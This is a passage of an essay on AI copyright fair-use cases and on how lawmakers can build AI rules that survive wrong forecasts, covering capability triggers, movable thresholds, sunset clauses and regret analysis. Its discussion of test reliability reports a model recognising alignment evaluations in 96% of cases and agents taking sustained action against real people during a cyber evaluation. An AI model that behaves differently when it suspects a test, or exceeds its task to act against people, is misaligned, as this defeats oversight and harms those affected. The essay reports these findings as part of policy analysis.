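Two days before Chhabria's ruling, Judge William Alsup of the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, had decided a similar case, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). He assumed the authors were right that training would lead to an "explosion" of competing works, but still ruled against them on this point. He had to give them the benefit of any doubt about the facts because Anthropic wanted to avoid a trial on the question.

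Alsup compared the authors' complaint to an objection to "training schoolchildren to write well", which would also produce competing works. He wrote that the Copyright Act exists to advance original works and "not to protect authors against competition". On this view, an author can object to a copy or a close imitation, but not to new books in the same genre, however many there are. Better evidence that AI works would flood the market could not have helped the authors, because Alsup had already granted that prediction in full.

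Chhabria called the comparison to a child learning to write "inapt", because one person with a model can produce countless books and a child who learns to write cannot. He is right about the difference in scale, but scale alone does not show that copyright should prevent the harm. Cheap printing presses also increase competition, and authors may not forbid them. Chhabria's better argument is that the model competes well partly because the company copied the authors' expression. This makes the fifth link in his chain, how much the copying improved the model, the most important.

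Alsup readily accepted a different prediction, that the publishing market would be destroyed if the law let anyone pirate books so long as they loosely intended some fair use later. Anthropic's own lawyer had said the same. Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them as a permanent library, and Alsup ruled that this was not fair use. The prediction didn't require a sales study, because each pirated copy takes the place of one that Anthropic could have bought. Courts seem willing to predict harm from common sense when it follows directly from the conduct, but ask for data when it depends on several intermediate steps.

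Anthropic settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion, and Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026. Mills describes the sum as a benchmark for training on unlicensed material, but Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful, and the trial he ordered was about the pirated library.

### The Copyright Office's position

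The US Copyright Office had taken a position on dilution a month before either ruling. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a pre-publication report released in May 2025, the office concluded that some training may be fair use and some may not, a point also highlighted in EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. On the fourth factor, the office took the same view Chhabria later took. It read the word "effect" in the statute broadly enough to include sales lost to works that don't copy anyone's text. It also judged that the speed and scale of AI output created a serious risk of diluting the market for works of the same kind as those in the training data, such as romance novels.

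The office acknowledged that this was uncharted territory. Its report offers a legal reading and a plausible mechanism but does not measure lost book sales, so it would not have supplied the evidence missing from the authors' case. Courts do not have to follow it. The U.S. Copyright Office's later summary of Chhabria's ruling, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, describes the dilution claim as "insufficiently pleaded". That description understates the problem, because the authors also lacked the evidence to support a better complaint.

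### What evidence could show dilution

Chhabria listed the questions that the authors had left open, and they amount to a research plan.

| Chhabria's question | Evidence that could answer it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Can Llama write such books, or will it soon? | Tests in which people use it to write whole books | The developer can change what the model will produce |
| Which books do AI-written ones compete with? | Sales by genre, and records of what the same customers buy | Readers and researchers often cannot tell which books AI wrote |
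| How many sales do the AI-written books take? | Sales before and after they appear, in exposed and less exposed genres | Tastes and prices change over the same period |
| How much of the harm comes from training on copyrighted books? | The same model trained with and without them | Few organisations besides the developers can afford it |

Amazon has records that could help answer the second question. Since 2023 it has required people who use its self-publishing service to disclose AI-generated text to the company, but it doesn't show these disclosures to customers. Lawyers could demand the records in a lawsuit.

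Chhabria's guesses about genre suggest a way to approach the third question. If sales by little-known romance novelists fell by 12% after AI books appeared, while sales of celebrity memoirs fell by 4%, the difference of 8 percentage points would be a first estimate of the flood's effect. Answering the fourth question would reduce that estimate, because Chhabria held that the right comparison is with a world in which companies still build language models but do not train them on copyrighted books. If those weaker models would have caused 6 of the 8 points, the copying is responsible for only 2. A judge would still have to decide whether a 2-point drop in sales is the "substantially adverse" effect that the law requires.

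Sales figures also reflect only the effects of past models. If AI is getting better at fiction, these figures will understate future harm, which matters because the fourth fair use factor covers effects on the potential market for a work. Experiments on readers' choices can provide somewhat earlier evidence of those effects.

In October 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon published the paper *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. They had writers with graduate training and three leading AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 prize-winning authors. Then 159 expert and ordinary readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for quality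 (a figure below 1 favours the humans). After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works, the preference reversed, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. The median cost was $81 per author.

The experiment bears on the question that Chhabria's plaintiffs had neglected most, because training on the copyrighted books changed the readers' minds. It is limited evidence about sales, since nobody bought anything, participants read 450-word passages rather than novels, and readers who know that AI wrote a book may avoid it. Training a model on one author's books is also much more targeted than mixing them with trillions of other words, as Meta did. A lawyer could still use the study to get past summary judgment if the judge accepted that its methods fit the case.

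The evidence from actual markets is better for images than for books. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam studied an online image marketplace and found that AI-made images crowded out human-made ones, although buyers gained from the wider choice. This supports Chhabria's guess that images would be among the most exposed works. The study leaves open how much of the crowding out depended on training with copyrighted images.

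### The first appeal and the OpenAI case

The first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training did not have to predict that AI works would flood the market. The case concerned ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had copied headnotes from Thomson Reuters' research service Westlaw to train a legal search engine. Headnotes are short summaries of legal points, written by Westlaw's editors. In February 2025, the trial judge ruled against ROSS and held that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", according to Ballard Spahr (2025). Chhabria and Alsup both rejected this lost-licence argument four months later.

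Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, expected the Third Circuit's treatment of market harm to matter for the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. At the argument in June 2026, the judges questioned whether the burden of proving that harm should drive the fair use analysis at all, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

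On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, which Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called "no more than an ordinary copyright case". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the court found that the fourth fair use factor, market harm, favored Thomson Reuters because ROSS was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. ROSS had advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and its executives hoped to replace Westlaw. Some law firms had already switched, so showing harm required little forecasting. The court also stressed that ROSS's system only retrieved passages from judges' opinions and wrote nothing. Lawyers still expect others to test the court's reasoning in the generative AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

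The next important test of dilution is a group of suits against OpenAI in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is considering requests for summary judgment. This time the plaintiffs have argued dilution. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 55 outside parties that filed briefs besides her own organisation, Authors Alliance, which supports broad fair use. Authors Alliance opposes the theory because "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". If lawful competition can count as harm whenever there is enough of it, publishers could one day use the rule against a search tool or a library. The R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) likewise argues that competition is not infringement. Alsup made both objections, and neither depends on whether AI works will flood the market.

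The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in its brief that a healthy market for licensing training data already exists. If Stein counts that market, the plaintiffs could rely on existing contracts instead of a forecast about readers. He is freer to do so than the California judges were, because the federal appeals court above him counted lost licence fees in a 1994 case about photocopied journal articles. That court also inferred harm without sales data in a 2024 case about the Internet Archive's lending of free digital copies of whole books. Chhabria refused to extend that inference to Llama, which does not give readers the authors' books, and Stein would have to decide whether harm from a flood of different books is as easy to predict.

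## Rules that hold up when a forecast is wrong

Judge Chhabria's ruling bound only thirteen authors, but a statute based on a wrong forecast binds everyone it covers until the legislature has the votes to change it. Lawmakers can make a rule depend less on one predicted date in several ways. Most of these postpone part of the decision until more is known, so they fail when the information comes late or nobody acts on it.

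### Triggers in place of dates

A capability trigger, like those in California's staged driving permits, takes effect when a test shows that AI can do a stated thing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea for frontier models in 2023 and has since joined Anthropic, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have specific protections in place if a model has a specific capability, and to delay release or further training if those protections are not ready.

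Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide someone with no special expertise through making a chemical or biological weapon. He suggests setting the "tripwire" at a better than 10% chance of success for a person with a college education, $50,000 and six months. A developer whose model crossed the tripwire could release it only if determined users reliably failed to get such advice from it. The developer would also have to keep the model's weights where terrorists were very unlikely to obtain them.

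Nobody can test for this capability directly, because doing so would involve making the weapon. Testers therefore set easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology, and reason that a model that fails those would also fail the real task. A model that passes may still be harmless, but a developer can leave a margin for error by adding protections when the capability looks near. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, several laboratories recently added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop such weapons.

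A trigger can appeal to a divided legislature because members who disagree about dates can still vote for the same one. A member who expects the capability in 2028 expects protections soon, while one who expects it in 2060 expects to pay for little except tests. In 2024 Transformer noted that if-then commitments resemble AI researchers' proposal for a "blueprint" that matches possible conditions to policy responses in advance. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, then proposed six capabilities that might deserve such preparation. By April 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon had safety policies that dealt with AI improving itself, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025).

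A rule's trigger can also be met without anyone acting on it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists conditions that people might have set in 2020 for pausing AI development, such as an AI that appears to deceive, and concludes that models have met or nearly met all of them. The author chose the list with hindsight, which weakens the argument. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, that policy did not change dramatically when AI passed professional examinations or when it got top marks on tests that their designers had expected to challenge it for years.

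Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should be wary of "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their importance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They would instead use the indicators to structure a continuing assessment. This avoids foolish automatic responses but removes the guarantee of a response, which made the trigger acceptable to the legislator who expects trouble in 2028. A statute could keep most of that guarantee by starting the duty automatically and letting an agency lift the duty if the agency publishes its reasons.

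Triggers that companies set for themselves are weaker still, because a company that keeps its promise may lose business to one that made none. Karnofsky suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause for a company that sees a competitor without such commitments about to build a more capable model. OpenAI added such a clause to its framework in April 2025. The clause is reasonable for each company, but if each believes that a reckless competitor is ahead, all can drop their commitments at once. Karnofsky thought that if-then commitments would eventually need regulation behind them.

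### Thresholds that an agency can move

A legislature can also set a number and let an agency change it. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance when algorithms or chips improve. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, extendable to six, so a change takes far less time than a new law.

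Thresholds based on a model's size go out of date quickly. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration gave an example in 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI had defined certain powerful models partly as having tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Meta then released an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that did better on several tests than a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

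An agency that can revise a compute threshold still has to know whether to raise or lower it, and the answer depends on the rule's target. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), distinguishes rules aimed at the frontier, meaning the strongest models of the day, from rules aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> after two years to cover the same capability. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Even at the lower rate, a threshold that followed the frontier would rise from 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> over the same two years, making it more than a hundred times the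 fixed-capability threshold.

Article 51's reference to the state of the art is consistent with a threshold that moves with the most advanced models. With such a threshold, the Commission would have to designate small but dangerous models one at a time, and it would need to know about them first.

### Reviews, sunsets and reopeners

A review clause requires someone to re-examine a rule by a set date. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires the Commission to report on the whole regulation by August 2029 and every four years after that, and to consider every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing. SB 53's annual review covers only the law's definitions of the models and developers it regulates. In both cases the rule stays in force if legislators ignore the review.

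A rule with a sunset clause ends unless legislators renew it, while a rule with a review clause stays in force unless they change it. The choice between them determines whether the rule's supporters or its opponents must find a majority. If the legislature is deadlocked, a sunset clause removes a protection that people need when the forecast of harm was right, and a review clause keeps a useless burden in place when the forecast was wrong.

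Sunset clauses also bind less than they appear to. Congress made its temporary internet tax moratorium permanent. The Export Administration Act did expire, in August 2001, when Congress could not agree on a replacement, but presidents used emergency powers to keep export controls running for the next 17 years.

Sunset clauses would be more useful if drafters tied them to the forecast. If a bill's sponsors say that AI will replace most office workers by 2030, the rule could expire in 2032. The sponsors would then have to defend their forecast before renewing the rule, and anyone who named an early date to create alarm would get a shorter law. A sponsor might avoid this by giving a forecast without a date, as the European Parliament did in 2017, so legislators would have to insist on a date.

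A reopener lets a court or agency change a settled order if the prediction behind it fails. Judge Mehta's is unusually loose because it sets no date and no measure of competition. The 1991 settlement over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska had a tighter one. Exxon agreed to pay up to $100 million more for damage that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, provided that the federal and state governments claimed the money between 2002 and 2006.

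In 2006 the governments asked Exxon for $92 million because oil had lingered under the beaches longer than expected. The governments dropped the claim in 2015, after the sea otters and harlequin ducks they had worried about had recovered. They spent nine years on the claim and received nothing, even with a date, a cap and a definition of what counted. In a market that changes as fast as AI, a dispute that long could outlast the order.

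### Buying evidence before deciding

Some rules are useful mainly because they produce evidence. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including with adversarial tests, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The definition of a serious incident requires harm already done, such as a death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, but regulators forecasting a disaster would learn most from near misses. A similar weakness kept the Hugging Face attack outside SB 53. A voluntary code of practice for these models adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition.

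A government can also postpone restrictions and gather evidence itself. In July 2024, NTIA (2024) recommended this for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run or alter them. The agency advised monitoring for risks without restricting the models then available. It wrote that it was "difficult to extrapolate their capabilities" from current evidence, as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). NTIA gave the unreliability of forecasts as a reason to wait, whereas von der Leyen had given it as a reason for a flexible budget.

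The plan had three steps: collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it. For each risk, including unlikely ones, officials would keep at least one leading indicator, a threshold for it, and a set of responses to consider if it crossed the threshold. Closed models would often be the best indicators, because open models tend to match them later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway". Officials have to act within it, since nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them.

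Monitoring can replace a forecast only if the lag between closed and open models is at least as long as the time it takes to adopt a restriction. Suppose that open models match closed ones after nine months and that a restriction takes 18 months to adopt. If officials wait until a closed model has the dangerous capability, they will finish nine months after an open model has it too. To finish in time, they would have to start nine months before any model had the capability, so they would still need a forecast.

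NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks, and the agency had no power to create that capacity itself. It also noted that restrictions would depend on other countries agreeing to them. That has become a larger problem because the best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, which an American rule on releases would not stop. Officials would still have learned from monitoring what to prepare for.

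### Measures that help on any timeline

Preparation of this kind also matters in the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, which separates policies that make sense only if AI arrives at a certain time from those worth having whether transformative AI comes in 2030, in 2050 or through a quite different technology. The first group includes aggressive near-term safety requirements and waiting to see what happens to jobs. The second includes technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate models, ways to track trends, and forums for international coordination.

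They also match policies to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to what a model can demonstrably do, because a model that helps design a pathogen is dangerous even before anyone sells it. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts, because interruptions waste it. Help for workers can wait for measured effects on jobs and wages, but a government needs years to build the systems that deliver it. On this view, the forecasts of office job losses by Amodei and others are a reason to prepare unemployment insurance now and expand it once those effects are measured.

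Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 that tests frontier models, is an example of an investment whose value does not depend on a forecast's date being right. Its staff would have been useful even if progress had stalled in 2024. The danger is that almost anyone can claim the same for their favourite programme. A data centre or a new department also costs money that could be spent elsewhere. Sarma and colleagues warn that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time.

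Once a laboratory has shown that AI can do something dangerous, society has what Toner calls an "adaptation buffer" before criminals can do it cheaply. Toner suggests that governments could use this time to stockpile protective equipment, screen orders for synthetic DNA or help power companies improve their security. They can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open models, or by recognising earlier that a capability is coming.

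She judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of this. She also wrote that AI that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming computer within a couple of years. These judgments suggest that the buffer would end around 2027, though "a couple of years" is a rough estimate. One defence she proposed, screening DNA orders, had already been weakened, because the screening rules came from an executive order by Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

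Toner does not expect adaptation to be enough if several threats arrive within a few years. She is less hopeful that it would help against AI that escapes human control, because we have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than us.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want policy to centre on resilience, which they call the most neglected part of the defences against AI risks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and strong models to remain widely available, so they doubt that making models behave well or keeping them from spreading can be enough. They also expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has effects.

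But slow organisations also delay defences, and criminals can use a capable model without waiting for a hospital to change how it works. The EU's NIS2 directive requires hospitals, energy companies and other essential services to manage cyber risks and report significant incidents. These requirements would be sensible even without AI. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and a month later the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for not fully doing so.

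### Choosing without agreed odds

Suppose an AI capability may arrive in 2028, in 2033 or after 2045, and a legislature must choose whether to require a strict licence now, adopt a capability trigger or wait. The table uses invented numbers to show the combined harm from AI and burden of the rule for each choice and arrival date.

| Choice | Arrives in 2028 | Arrives in 2033 | Arrives after 2045 | Largest regret |
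|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict licence now | 20 | 40 | 70 | 65 |
| Capability trigger | 30 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| Waiting | 100 | 50 | 5 | 80 |

The usual method is to multiply each cost by its probability, add the results for each option, and choose the option with the lowest total. A legislator who gives the three dates probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gets 27 for the licence, 29.5 for the trigger and 85.5 for waiting, and votes for the licence. A colleague who gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8 gets 63, 26 and 16.5, and votes to wait. If neither can persuade the other about the probabilities, the calculation does not help them agree.

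Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the future that occurs. If the capability comes after 2045, waiting is the best choice, at 5, so the licence, at 70, has a regret of 65. If the capability comes in 2028, waiting has a regret of 80. The trigger's regret is never more than 20. Because this is the smallest maximum regret of the three, the trigger is the choice under the minimax regret rule, which doesn't require anyone to agree on a probability.

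Robust decision making, which RAND researchers developed, uses the same idea on a larger scale. Analysts test each policy against many possible futures, often thousands, to find the conditions in which it does badly. They then revise the policy to deal with those conditions and test it again. They consider probabilities at the end, when they ask how confident someone would have to be to prefer a different policy.

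In the example, if the chance of 2033 stays at 10%, the trigger has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of 2028 is between about 18% and 75%. Two legislators could differ by 50 percentage points on the chance of 2028 and still both prefer the trigger. The pair above could not agree because one put the chance of 2028 below that range and the other put it above.

Minimax regret still requires judgment about the future, because someone has to decide which futures go in the table. If the legislature left out the possibility that the capability arrives after 2045, the licence and the trigger would tie, each with a largest regret of 10. The rule gives every included future full weight, however unlikely it is, so people who want a particular result can argue about which futures to include instead of how likely they are.

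### What happens when the test misses

The trigger's figure of 30 for 2028 holds only if the test detects the capability in time. If it does not, the protections come late, and the figure might be 95. The trigger's largest regret is then 75, so the licence is the better choice, with a largest regret of 65.

A legislature willing to estimate how often tests fail can be less severe. If the test misses one time in four, the trigger costs about 46 on average in 2028, its largest regret is about 26, and it remains the best choice. The licence would be better only if the test missed more than about 85% of the time. The dispute is then about the test's reliability, which researchers can study now, rather than about a date.

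Current evidence gives little reason for confidence that early warnings are reliable. According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), an early warning works only if evaluators have thought of the ways a model could do harm, the warning sign appears before the dangerous capability, and the gap between them is large enough to notice. The paper found that nobody could predict the size of this gap or show that it exists. If a dangerous capability needs three times as much computation as its warning sign, and a company's next model uses ten times as much as its last, the company can pass both between one test and the next.

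Models have also become better at recognising tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which examines how a model chooses to behave. A model that recognises a chemistry test does not necessarily fail it on purpose, and the correct answers are the same whether or not it is being tested. The finding is more serious for triggers that depend on conduct, such as whether a model will deceive its developer, because good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

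Sometimes nobody runs the test that a law relies on. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening its security. The pause was responsible, but a law that relied on those tests would have had no working trigger in the meantime. Such a law should specify whether a model counts as safe or dangerous until somebody tests it.

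Irreversible harm raises a different problem. If a missed test in 2028 could cause a loss of 10,000 instead of 95, the trigger's regret becomes the largest in the table, and minimax regret favours the licence even if hardly anyone expects that future. Sarma and colleagues note that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any amount of precaution. Legislators still have to judge whether a catastrophe is plausible enough to include in the table.

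The people who set and review a trigger may also depend on the companies it binds. According to Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's results. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a Llama model to a public ranking. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the related argument that weakened risk thresholds endanger American defence and infrastructure. The James Martin Center wants a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts decide together which capabilities need limits. The developers would bring knowledge that nobody else has, but also an interest in loose limits, so the outside experts would need their own access to the models.

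Rules that change easily discourage companies from preparing early, even when every change is justified. Two days before exporters had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it, so the companies that had prepared early wasted their money. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European experts for *Governing rapid technological change* and found a consensus that whether AI rules stay useful will depend more on enforcement than on their scope or technical wording. The experts also thought the AI Act's claim to be future-proof was already in doubt, because the Commission had proposed loosening the EU's digital rules in its Digital Omnibus package. Few of the experts came from industry, and people from industry might have said more about the cost of the original rules.

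### The case for a firm rule now

These failures are the best argument for a strict early rule. A ban or a licence can work without a test that detects a capability in time, and companies have more trouble influencing a rule that leaves a regulator little discretion. Barnett and Thiergart would allow regulation based on tests, but they want developers to publish the assumptions behind the tests, have outside experts examine them, and stop development if the assumptions do not hold up. They think many of the assumptions cannot be justified at present, so their proposal might in practice halt development until the science improved.

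International law contains a firm early rule that has worked reasonably well. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them on the battlefield. The forecast was that cheap lasers would blind large numbers of soldiers, and nobody can say whether that would have happened. Even if the forecast was wrong, the ban did little harm, because armies could still use lasers to aim and measure distance.

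Whether a firm rule is wise depends largely on the loss from a false alarm. If the licence in the example caused a loss of 20 after 2045 instead of 70, its largest regret would be 15, lower than that of even a trigger that worked perfectly. A rule that bans one narrow use, or requires companies to guard their weights against theft, might keep the loss close to 20. A halt to all work above a certain amount of computation would cause a larger loss, because it would also stop research that turned out to be safe and useful. Sarma and colleagues add that premature rules favour large companies that can afford to comply, and that nobody can count the inventions such rules prevent.

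### What a forecast in a legal record should state

Barnett and Thiergart's demand that assumptions be declared would also suit legislative findings and agency preambles. A legislature that relies on a forecast could record the forecast's basic parts, what interest its source has, and what would show it to be wrong. It could do this for Kokotajlo's estimate to the Senate, for example.

| Item | What the record should state | Kokotajlo's estimate |
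|---|---|---|
| Capability | Something an outsider could check | AI companies automate the whole AI research process |
| Date | A date or range, with the day on which the forecaster gave it | By the end of 2028; given in September 2026 |
| Probability | The chance that it happens by then | About 50% |
| Method | Survey, trend, model or personal judgment, and the main assumptions | Personal judgment |
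| Source's interest | Money, position or reputation at stake | He leads a group known for forecasts of rapid progress |
| What would show it wrong | If possible, something observable before the date | For example, a long slowdown in the growth of METR's time horizons |

The last item is the hardest to fill in because a forecast of 50% is compatible with either outcome. Legislators can judge the forecaster only over many predictions, so they need an earlier sign to correct the law in time. Sarma and colleagues give examples of such signs. If AI systems completed software projects lasting several weeks, for instance, planners who expect slow progress would have to revise their assumptions. They rate specific timeline predictions "Low" for robustness and the general shift towards earlier dates "High".

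Their report is also a good example of disclosure. It states that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, under human direction and with human fact-checking, so readers can decide whether it matters that three AI companies' products helped write a report on the future of AI.

Under "method", the record should include what the forecaster assumed about the law itself. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts can change what they predict by attracting money and prompting regulation. If a legislature believes a warning, passes a good rule and prevents the harm, the forecast will look wrong to anyone who reads only the prediction. A forecaster who gives one probability of the harm with the rule and another without it can be judged fairly afterwards, and also shows the legislature how much the rule is expected to achieve.
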